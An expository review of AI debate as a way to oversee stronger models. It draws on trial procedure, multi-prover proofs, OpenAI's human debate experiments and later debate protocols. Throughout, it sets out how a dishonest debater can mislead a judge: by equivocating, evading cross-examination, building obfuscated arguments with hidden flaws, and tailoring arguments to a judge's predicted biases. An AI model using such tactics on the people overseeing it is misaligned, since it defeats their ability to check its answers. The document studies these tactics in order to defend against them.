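When both lawyers were partisan, a lopsided case looked closer than it was, because the lawyer with the weaker case searched harder and left out nearly all the unfavorable evidence. Lind and colleagues saw this as a safeguard, since investigators may by chance find mostly evidence for one side. But if the evidence they found was representative, the court underestimates the stronger case. A neutral lawyer who faced a partisan was at a disadvantage regardless of the evidence, which suggests that a debater who gives a balanced account could lose to one who only argues to win.

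In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek designed an experiment in which one party to a dispute deserved to win and the other had a damaging fact to hide. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled what information came out, and a referee listened passively before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions. If only the party in the wrong knew about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial referees uncovered more and decided more accurately. If the party in the right had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better on both measures. An opponent therefore helps if it has some idea of what to look for. Two copies of one AI model should meet this condition, since each knows roughly what the other knows.

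Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, examined cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden and found that referees did not draw the inferences that Shin's model requires. Referees in the adversarial version were more inclined than the questioning referees to split the disputed money equally, and their decisions were less accurate. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing but the Truth*, reported more encouraging results from experiments on competing experts. They found that competition led experts to tell the truth and helped listeners make better decisions, contrary to models of communication in which people have little reason to trust a speaker with a stake in the outcome.

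Thibaut and Walker ended up with a limited case for adversarial procedure. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) collected their experiments, and Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, called it "a bold attempt" to determine which system better serves justice. Three years later, in *A Theory of Procedure*, the subject of *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they separated disputes over what is true from conflicts of interest, such as how to divide property. They favored letting the parties control the presentation of the case in conflicts of interest, but giving a neutral third party control of both the investigation and the decision in disputes over truth. Debate is meant for questions about what is true, so their theory seems to support using the inquisitorial model. But that model requires a neutral party who can investigate, and debate is for questions the supervisor cannot investigate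 unaided.

### What sways jurors, trial judges and lawyers

People also bring their own attitudes to a case. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 410 mock jurors answer a questionnaire about their background and their views on workplace fairness. The jurors then read the same summary of a wrongful-dismissal case and gave a verdict. A program trained on 273 of the jurors correctly predicted 81.8% of the other 137 jurors' verdicts from their questionnaires alone. The majority vote of three professional jury consultants was right 69.3% of the time, and always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 57% of the time.

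Because everyone read the same case, the differences between verdicts must come from the jurors. But these jurors decided alone after reading a summary, and attitudes may matter less after a full trial and a jury discussion. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges, partly to dilute such leanings. However, a model that can predict a judge's leanings from a short questionnaire could also choose arguments to suit them, and training a debater to win rewards this.

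Trial judges have training and experience that jurors lack, but irrelevant factors can still influence them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on how well trial judges and statistical tools predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Trial judges can consider things that the tools do not record, such as remorse, but a defendant's demeanor or the judge's own tiredness may also affect the prediction. Studies comparing trial judges with algorithms have produced mixed results. Advice from algorithms has so far changed decisions modestly at most, and trial judges often override it.

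Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focused on such predictions because later events show whether they were right. Verdicts usually can't be checked this way. Damaska had pointed out that researchers can hardly measure the accuracy of real trials, because they would need to know independently what happened. Courts have long used adversarial trials, but that history doesn't show how often the trials get the facts right, which weakens any argument that AI debate should work because trials do.

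According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), playing a partisan role biases lawyers' interpretation of the evidence, their beliefs and their judgments towards the side they represent. Spamann (2020) found in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that this bias appears quickly and survives attempts to correct it. A lawyer who has come to believe in a weak case can argue for it sincerely, so jurors who watch for signs of dishonesty may not find any.

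### Matching a trial to a debate

| Part of a trial | Counterpart in AI debate | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Debater | The debater chooses what to defend |
| Jury or trial judge | A person, or a model that predicts a person's verdicts | The verdicts also train the debaters |
| Expert witness | The debater's superhuman knowledge | No independent expert may be able to check it |
| Physical evidence and documents | Parts of the question that a debater reveals | Many disputes are about reasoning, with nothing to reveal |
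| Rules of evidence | Limits on what debaters may say and show | Developers have no comparable experience to draw on |
| Burden of proof | None in the basic game | A debater can argue that the question cannot be settled |

Expert testimony is the part of a trial most like supervising a superhuman system, since jurors have to judge a dispute between people who know far more than they do. But an expert witness is usually a different person from the advocate and has a professional reputation to protect. An AI debater is both expert and advocate, and the judge has no other source of expertise.

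Debate also needs something like the unforgeable evidence that Milgrom and Roberts assumed. When a question is too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of it, such as a passage from a web page, provided that what they reveal cannot be a lie. They observed that two agents could argue forever about whether a coin landed heads if neither could show the coin.

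### Choosing a side

In a trial, a lawyer argues the client's side. Debaters choose their own answers, so no agent has the job of fooling the judge, as Irving and colleagues pointed out. Two agents that choose the same answer can still compete, each trying to add a point or objection that the other missed. A defense lawyer could not agree with the prosecution in this way, because the defendant would then have no defense.

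In AI debate, a single exposed flaw is enough to lose, whereas a prosecutor with one discredited witness may still win on the rest of the evidence. Competitive debaters also lose credit for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to punish an agent whose opponent shows that it has been misleading, even if the original question then remains unanswered, so an agent with the right answer can lose. That would be a serious failure in a court, where the verdict decides what happens to someone, but in training the verdict is a reward meant to make misleading the judge a losing strategy.

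Most experiments have nevertheless gone back to the courtroom arrangement by assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues did this in their small 2018 experiment with images of handwritten digits. They also recommended it for debates between people, who might otherwise both tell the truth because they prefer to. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest.

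Assigning sides to debaters is a good way to measure whether the truth has an advantage. It does not test whether agents that choose freely will settle on the truth, or whether an agent will challenge a falsehood that it could defend just as easily. It may also make the judge's task harder than in the original game, because the debater with the wrong answer usually has less evidence. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, a contest between partisans helped the side with less evidence.

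### Advocates of unequal skill

Adversarial trials work poorly if one side has much better lawyers or much more money. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each side's spending on investigation depends mainly on private wealth, which can lead to large inequalities, so a procedure in which the state controls the spending may be better. For example, Murthy and colleagues noted that a full engagement with a jury consultant can cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than public defenders and many small firms can pay.

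Debate faces the same problem, since an agent much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same model for both agents to remove this difference in strength. They also considered letting each agent see the other's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it works on a question. This would be like letting each lawyer read the other's private notes. They expected it to make intentional lies trivial to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of the judge.

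Identical debaters can still have unequal positions, since one may benefit from speaking first or last. Irving and colleagues suggested letting both speak at once, or giving one side a fixed bonus like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go. A harder problem is that one answer may take more turns to defend than the other, as with the machine whose ten parts all had to be sound, and equal skill does not help the honest side when its answer is the one that takes longer.

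Two copies of a model also have the same gaps in their knowledge. In Block and colleagues' experiment, the adversarial version worked when the party in the right had a clue about what the other was hiding. Copies of one model are likely to have such clues about each other's deliberate lies, but not about an error they both believe. Lawyers from different firms, with different training and sources, have a better chance of catching each other's honest mistakes.

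## Cross-examination in court, in multi-prover proofs and in AI debate

In a common-law trial, each side can question the other's witnesses, and the witnesses have to answer. In the basic debate game of 2018, a debater could question its opponent, but the opponent didn't have to answer. Researchers at OpenAI added a form of cross-examination in 2019, after debates between people had gone badly without it. The name comes from the courtroom, but the technique works more like a type of interactive proof that complexity theorists introduced in 1988, in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate with each other.

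### Questioning a witness in court

The lawyer who calls a witness asks questions first. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines, often with leading questions that allow only a yes or a no. The cross-examiner may try to show that the witness had a poor view, has a reason to lie, or told a different story earlier. Proving that the story changed requires a record of the earlier version. In American civil cases, lawyers can question a witness under oath in a deposition, long before the trial, and read out the answers if the witness says something else at trial.

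John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a classic American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He based this on experience rather than measurements, and he admitted that a skilful cross-examiner can also make the truth look like falsehood. Damaska had the same worry about reliable witnesses, and experiments give it some support. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) had five- and six-year-olds take part in a staged event and later questioned them in the style of a cross-examination. The children changed many of their answers, including correct ones. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) found that adult witnesses also gave up correct answers under cross-examination. These experiments show that hostile questions can damage truthful testimony, but not how often they expose a deliberate lie, which matters more for debate.

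Courts also keep witnesses apart. In American federal trials, either side can have witnesses sent out of the courtroom so that they do not hear each other testify. The same idea appears in the biblical story of Susanna, in which two elders accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel questions the elders separately and asks each what kind of tree it was. They name different trees, which discredits their accusation. They had agreed on a story but not on that detail, and neither could hear the other's answer.

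### Two provers in separate rooms

In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) formalized this arrangement and compared it to a criminal investigation. Two suspects have carefully prepared a joint alibi, and an interrogator questions them in separate rooms. An alibi that survives is convincing because the suspects can no longer talk to each other and cannot predict random questions. The suspects represent two provers with unlimited computing power, and the interrogator represents the verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues also imagined a customer who uses two bank cards to prove her identity to a machine that stops the cards from communicating.

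Ben-Or and colleagues' purpose was cryptography. Many cryptographic methods assume that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and there were few candidates for such functions. They replaced this assumption with the physical separation of the provers. In their key technique, a prover commits to a 0 or a 1 without revealing it yet. Suppose Vanna, the verifier, faces two provers, Pat and his partner Paula.

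1. Pat and Paula share a secret random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2.
2. Vanna tosses a coin and tells only Pat the result.
3. Pat sends her his bit plus r if the coin shows heads, or his bit minus r if it shows tails, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. This number alone tells Vanna nothing about the bit.
4. Later, Vanna asks Paula for r and works out the bit.

To turn a 0 into a 1, Paula would have to give a value of r that is one too low if the coin landed heads and one too high if it landed tails. She has not seen the coin, so the lie works at most half the time, and n repetitions reduce her chance of success to at most 1 in 2^n.

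Ben-Or and colleagues proved that using more than two provers adds no power, but they did not know whether two provers could do more than one. The answer depends on whether a dishonest prover can adapt its answers to earlier questions. A single prover can, but an oracle, which in this setting is a fixed list of answers to every possible question, cannot. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier with several provers can settle exactly the same problems as a verifier with an oracle.

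Two provers can replace the list because Vanna can check one against the other. She asks Pat all her questions, then picks one at random and asks Paula the same question. Paula sees only that question, so her possible answers form a fixed list. If Vanna asks 100 questions and even one of Pat's answers differs from the list, she has at least a 1% chance of catching him. If this happens in each of 1,000 rounds, the chance that she never catches him is below 1 in 20,000.

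Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that the problems with multi-prover interactive proofs (the class MIP) are exactly those in NEXP. They described the oracle, whose answers are fixed in advance, as a very long proof that the verifier can check quickly. Spot checks would normally miss one false line in an exponentially long proof. The honest provers therefore encode the proof as a polynomial, much as Lund and colleagues had done for the permanent, and the verifier tests whether the answers come from such a polynomial. Babai and colleagues traced the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the "seemingly slight difference" between a prover who can adapt and answers fixed in advance. NEXP is provably larger than P, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is, so their result gave the first efficient proofs for problems known to have no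 polynomial-time solution.

Babai and colleagues also mentioned Peterson and Reif's older description of NEXP as a game in which two players who cannot communicate with each other face one opponent who communicates with both. AI debate with cross-examination has the same structure. Alice and an earlier copy of Alice are on one side, and Bob questions both.

### From a cat's eye to physics puzzles

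For the first debates between people at OpenAI, Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal only one pixel of it. In their example, Alice says truthfully that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green some other way, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until Bob runs out of stories, and then Alice reveals the pixel. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

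Most questions have nothing to reveal that is as definite as a pixel's color. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI moved on to these harder questions, looking for rules under which a layperson could get good answers from experts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers.

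At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to have workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judge the transcripts, and to compare their accuracy with that of judges who saw only the question or one explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers rushed, and the team then brought in smart, motivated judges. These judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

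The team then raised its standard. It wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. A small statistical edge over a baseline would not be enough, because in theory the honest side has a systematic advantage.

They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a good grasp of the concepts. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. They needed questions that the debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often could not. Such questions were hard to find. One about slinkies, the toy springs, failed because videos show what happens but nobody on the team could explain why. Several others turned out to have a second defensible answer.

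Dishonest debaters avoided losing by evading questions. When asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density were uneven, one claimed not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. Dishonest debaters could also break a problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework, so the honest side had to attack instead of building a case.

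Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with a structured game.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each has two to four claims in support of a main claim, with a limit of 250 characters in total.
2. Both then write objections to parts of the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to its own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which.
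5. When the debate reaches its maximum depth, or no objection is still in dispute, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

The judge was to assume that exactly one debater was honest. Any claim both debaters accepted therefore counted as true, and a debater lost if the other exposed them as a liar. Complexity theorists had studied a similar assumption. Ben-Or and colleagues cited a result by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz that a verifier with two oracles, one of which may be dishonest, can decide every problem in PSPACE.

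### Words that change their meaning

Narrowing a debate to one claim caused a new problem, because a short claim without its context is often ambiguous. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. X may be true in one sense but imply Y only in another sense, in which it is false. The debater uses whichever sense the current challenge requires. The judge cannot just punish vagueness, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be vague too.

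In one example from the writeup, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, including two "between 5 and 10". The debater wins only by never saying whether that range includes 5. If it does, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in the range is 7.

The physics debates were about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The total displacement hardly changes, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and air weighs almost nothing. But the ice itself does displace more than before, because it has to make up for the water the bubble displaced. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending the increase, and the ice with its air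 when defending the overflow. The honest debater could point this out, but judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

The team added cross-examination to address this problem. A debater may pick an earlier statement by the opponent and write a question of up to 200 characters about it. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it made that statement, replies in up to 200 characters. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

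Barnes and colleagues worked through three cases. In the iceberg case, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice and the air below the waterline or only to the ice.

- The copy usually answers "only the ice". The displacement of the ice does increase, but an overflow requires the total to increase. The honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow.
- The copy usually answers "the ice and the air". The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink but escapes.
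- The copy refuses to answer, or says that neither is right. The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the reply to the judge as evidence of evasion.

The honest side should win reliably in the first two cases. Barnes and colleagues only hoped it would in the last, and they suspected that any dishonest strategy that beat cross-examination would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

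### Why an earlier copy has to commit

The copy does not know what happened after the statement it is asked about, so it cannot tell which meaning would be convenient. If its replies agree, the debater has in effect committed to one meaning, and the honest side can attack whatever is false under that meaning. If they disagree, the honest side can show the judge two contradictory replies. A witness in court, by contrast, remembers the earlier testimony and hears which points the lawyers dispute. Copying is easy with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested running several copies of a model or removing the earlier messages of the debate from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it whether a proposition is true or false.

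A dishonest debater can also use cross-examination. If an honest debater gave a careless answer one time in ten, an opponent who asked a question ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one careless answer, and could show the judge only that one. The judge would need to know how many times the opponent had asked.

In theory, commitment has a large effect. The halving argument behind the 2018 theorem works only if Alice can state the full contents of a computation's memory at each midpoint, which limits the game to PSPACE. If the memory is too large, she can describe it only loosely. This does little harm in the first round, because Bob knows exactly which midpoint follows from the agreed start and which would lead to Alice's false result. He asks about a digit where the two differ and challenges the half that her reply makes false. But in later rounds the beginning, middle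 and end of the disputed stretch may all be loose descriptions, each fitting an enormous number of exact contents, so Bob can no longer tell which half is wrong by asking a few questions.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate for any digit of the memory at any step. These copies do not know which stretch is in dispute, so their replies, if consistent, form a fixed record of the whole computation, like Paula's list of answers. Barnes and colleagues assumed that Bob could predict this record because he and Alice are copies of the same model. He leads the debate to a single step where the record goes wrong, and that step involves few enough digits for the judge to read. If Alice then changes one of the digits, Bob shows the judge the earlier copy's reply.

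Nobody writes the record down, so it can be exponentially long. A problem is in NEXP if every yes answer has an exponentially long proof whose steps are easy to check one at a time. Debate with cross-examination can therefore settle questions in NEXP.

Real players cannot reach this optimum. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) lists results of this kind and states that they assume a judge who can solve any problem in P, models of unlimited strength, and training that reaches optimal play. One reader objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal players that the safety arguments describe. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions is a reason to trust it more. The objection is harder to escape for cross-examination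 than for the 2018 game, because theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, whereas the objector had to assume that PSPACE is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore considered debaters that run in polynomial time. They let both debaters and the judge question separate copies, and let the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of questions that need human judgement stays the same however long the computation is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, without cross-examination, any question a debate can settle needs only a logarithmic number of checks by the judge. The proof uses "recursive cross-examination", but there the term means that Bob points to an alleged error in Alice's simulation of the judge, not that he questions an earlier copy.

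Questioning separate copies also helps with random steps, such as those in Alice's claim that 100 coin tosses all came up heads. In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, and the result decides the toss. The result is random if either number is, so Alice cannot steer the sequence towards heads. If she breaks the rules or states the wrong probability for a toss, Bob stops the debate, and the judge checks only that toss.

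### A test of commitment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues had already measured the value of committing in advance, in the only machine experiment in their 2018 paper. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge, a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels of ink. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal, four or six in total, and could not misreport them. The debaters were not trained. A search program with full access to the judge picked each move after trying 10,000 continuations.

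In one version, the liar named a false digit at the start, and the judge only compared it with the true one. Irving and colleagues played this game three times for each of the nine possible lies, averaged the three results to reduce the effect of chance in the search, and counted a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. In the other version, the liar named nothing, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. The liar could aim for any of the nine false digits in both versions, but in the second it could wait to see how the game went before choosing.

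| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment raised the honest side's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and by 25.5 with four. Even without commitment, the judge was more accurate after a debate than when shown random pixels. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest side won 81.5% of games when it moved second but only 67.4% when it moved first.

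The liar's remaining wins clustered on a few digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest side could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. The experiment is good evidence that a liar does worse when it has to commit to a claim early. It does not test cross-examination, because a pixel has only one meaning and the liar was committed to a digit, not to the details of an argument.

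### What came from where

Barnes and colleagues credited the idea of cross-examination to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. They did not mention courts or multi-prover proofs in that credit, so any influence from either has to be judged by how the method works.

| Part of AI cross-examination | Closest source | What is different there |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent asks the questions | Trials | In an interactive proof, the verifier asks them |
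| A debater quotes an earlier answer to expose a change of story | Trials, especially depositions | The witness remembers the earlier answer |
| The copy does not know what happened later | Multi-prover proofs | The provers may plan together beforehand, but never learn what the other is asked |
| Answers become a fixed record | Multi-prover proofs | The verifier enforces this with random checks |
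| The dispute narrows to one claim | The 2018 debate theorem | A computation splits exactly, while an argument may not |

Cross-examination in AI debate takes the role of the questioner from the courtroom, but the reason to expect the questions to work comes from the theory of multi-prover proofs. Neither Wigmore's praise for cross-examination nor the experiments in which it confused truthful witnesses is therefore strong evidence about the AI version. *LM vs LM* (2023) stays closer to the courtroom. It has no debate, and one language model questions another about a claim the other has made, to find out whether the claim is false. *LM vs LM* tested this on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, partly with false answers that the models had been prompted to give.

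### Copying a person

Human debaters can't be copied as they were earlier in a debate, so Barnes and colleagues needed substitutes for cross-examining a copy. One was backtracking. If a debater gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question, both debaters return to the round the question was about, the opponent confirms an answer, and they replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater has been able to predict the other's answers to every question that mattered, which has the same effect as if the other had committed to those answers. A losing debater could backtrack forever, so the method depends on good faith.

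Their other substitute would use teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. Suppose Ann suspects that Ben has tailored an answer to suit the debate so far. Ben's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the statement being questioned, and answers the same question. Ann's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and Ann's team wins if Ann's partner correctly guesses which answer came from Ben's partner. This resembles keeping witnesses apart, but the researchers had not tried it. A reader commented on the writeup that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge on any pretext.

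Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but this impression is much weaker evidence than a measured success rate of 90%. They also described problems with using it to train machines. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move and cannot coordinate in secret. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, whereas the 2018 proposal relied on what happens at equilibrium. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater may also get no credit for becoming less dishonest.

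In August 2020 Barnes publicly asked for volunteers to attack the rules. She planned to start with a few people and, if the rules held up, recruit more or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The OpenAI team had meanwhile run into a weakness that cross-examination does not fix, which is that an argument can be too large for either debater to find its flaw.

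## Arguments too large to check and the protocols built to handle them

In 2020 the OpenAI team found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, called this the obfuscated argument problem and offered no rule that would fix it. Theorists have since designed several debate protocols to address it, but each works only for certain kinds of argument.

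### A flaw that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument is long, and only a few of its steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps contain the errors. The honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, gives a simple example. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these subclaims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The honest debater can present a test showing that the number is not prime, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater then replies that this proof must have a mistake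 somewhere too.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat a real debate, because a mistake in the proof should be much easier to find than a factor. They worried more about the physics puzzles, where they could not tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones. A debater can build this kind of dishonest argument by choosing a subclaim that sounds reasonable, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then defends both statements in the same way.

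A formal example shows how well this hides the flaw. Suppose F is false, and the debater picks an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false. Supporting each claim in the same way with a new statement gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

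If a debate follows a random path down to a single step, it has a 1/N chance of exposing the only flaw in an N-step argument. With 1,024 steps, the liar wins 1,023 debates out of 1,024 on average, while an honest debater with a correct argument of the same size wins them all. A 95% chance of seeing the liar lose even once would require just over 3,000 debates, which is more work than reading the whole argument.

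The honest side cannot avoid the comparison by keeping its arguments short. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of honest arguments for some of the physics puzzles, and these had 20 to 30 claims when less than half complete. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

Rules that reward confidence make things worse. If a step is 98% likely to be true and the honest debater says so, a liar who says 99.99% looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore proposed a proper scoring rule, under which debaters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

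In the 2018 theorem, Bob always knows which half of Alice's computation is wrong, because he has unlimited computing power. Obfuscated arguments work because real debaters lack that power. Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to have it, but had hoped that a model's compact concepts would let it pick out the right part of an enormous argument. They came to see this as too optimistic. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. If the debaters have only polynomial time, debate can settle only questions in MA, the class of problems where a polynomial-time verifier who tosses coins can check a written proof of polynomial length.

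One reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would work when the honest debater has only a feeling, from solving many problems, that a certain approach makes things messy. She also said the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments. The claim that such arguments are easy to build therefore rests on a small group's experience with one kind of puzzle.

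Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough that a debater can find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. The later protocols each rely on one of these properties.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires arguments small enough to write out. It is called doubly-efficient because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. The protocol again treats human judgement as a black box. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, consulting a person when the step depends on human judgement. If Bob accepts every step, Alice wins.

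Bob can find any flaw because he can check every step himself. For a computation that takes T steps and uses S memory, each debater's work grows roughly as T log T and the judge's as S log T. The honest side can win with this much work even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions go to actual people. After training, no questions go to people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

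Human judgement varies, so Alice states a probability for each step that depends on it, and the judge settles a challenge by collecting many human answers to the disputed question. The guarantee holds only if the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probability of every human answer by some small amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the protocol with its constants. If K is 1, the judge needs tens of millions of independent answers to settle one disputed step. That number does not grow with the length of the argument, but no developer could collect so many answers. Proofs of this kind usually give constants much larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer.

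The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the main advantage of the 2018 game, which let debaters focus on one part of an argument too large for anyone to write down. A programmer model, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and the transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. When Alice simulates the judge's calculation in m elementary operations and Bob points to an error, the judge reads the log₂ m bits of Bob's message and three more, which are Alice's values for the disputed operation and its two inputs. For a million operations, the judge therefore reads 23 bits. If the answer depends on every bit of a question of length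 n, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most about three bits. The paper's figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question is close to this minimum, but a calculation with n³ operations on a question of that length would require 63. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They show that reading time need not limit debate, but they do not help when Bob cannot find the error.

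### Doubt spread over many claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back zooming in on parts of the argument and no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits up the problem, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's figure favors her answer.
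2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims whose answers settle it.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of answers is.
4. The scorer works out what Bob's new figures imply about the original claim and compares this with his earlier figure. Alice gains if there is a gap in the direction she named and loses if it goes the other way. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
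5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new figures.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These figures imply that the original claim is false, as he said before. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 10 points, but one time in ten she loses 90, so on average she gains nothing. To come out ahead on average, she would have to know more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

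A dishonest Bob can use the same figures to deny a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, he can say that exactly one is false. His error is 100 points on the original claim but only 10 on each subclaim, and splitting each subclaim into ten more reduces it to 1. The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. A way of splitting up a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is about 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each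 level, so Bob still loses more for his shrinking errors than he gained by his original lie.

In code review, a programmer model would meet the condition by supplying so many tests that doubting any one of them hardly matters. If the program fails in a way that neither debater can find, Bob assigns low probabilities to Alice's claims, and she cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

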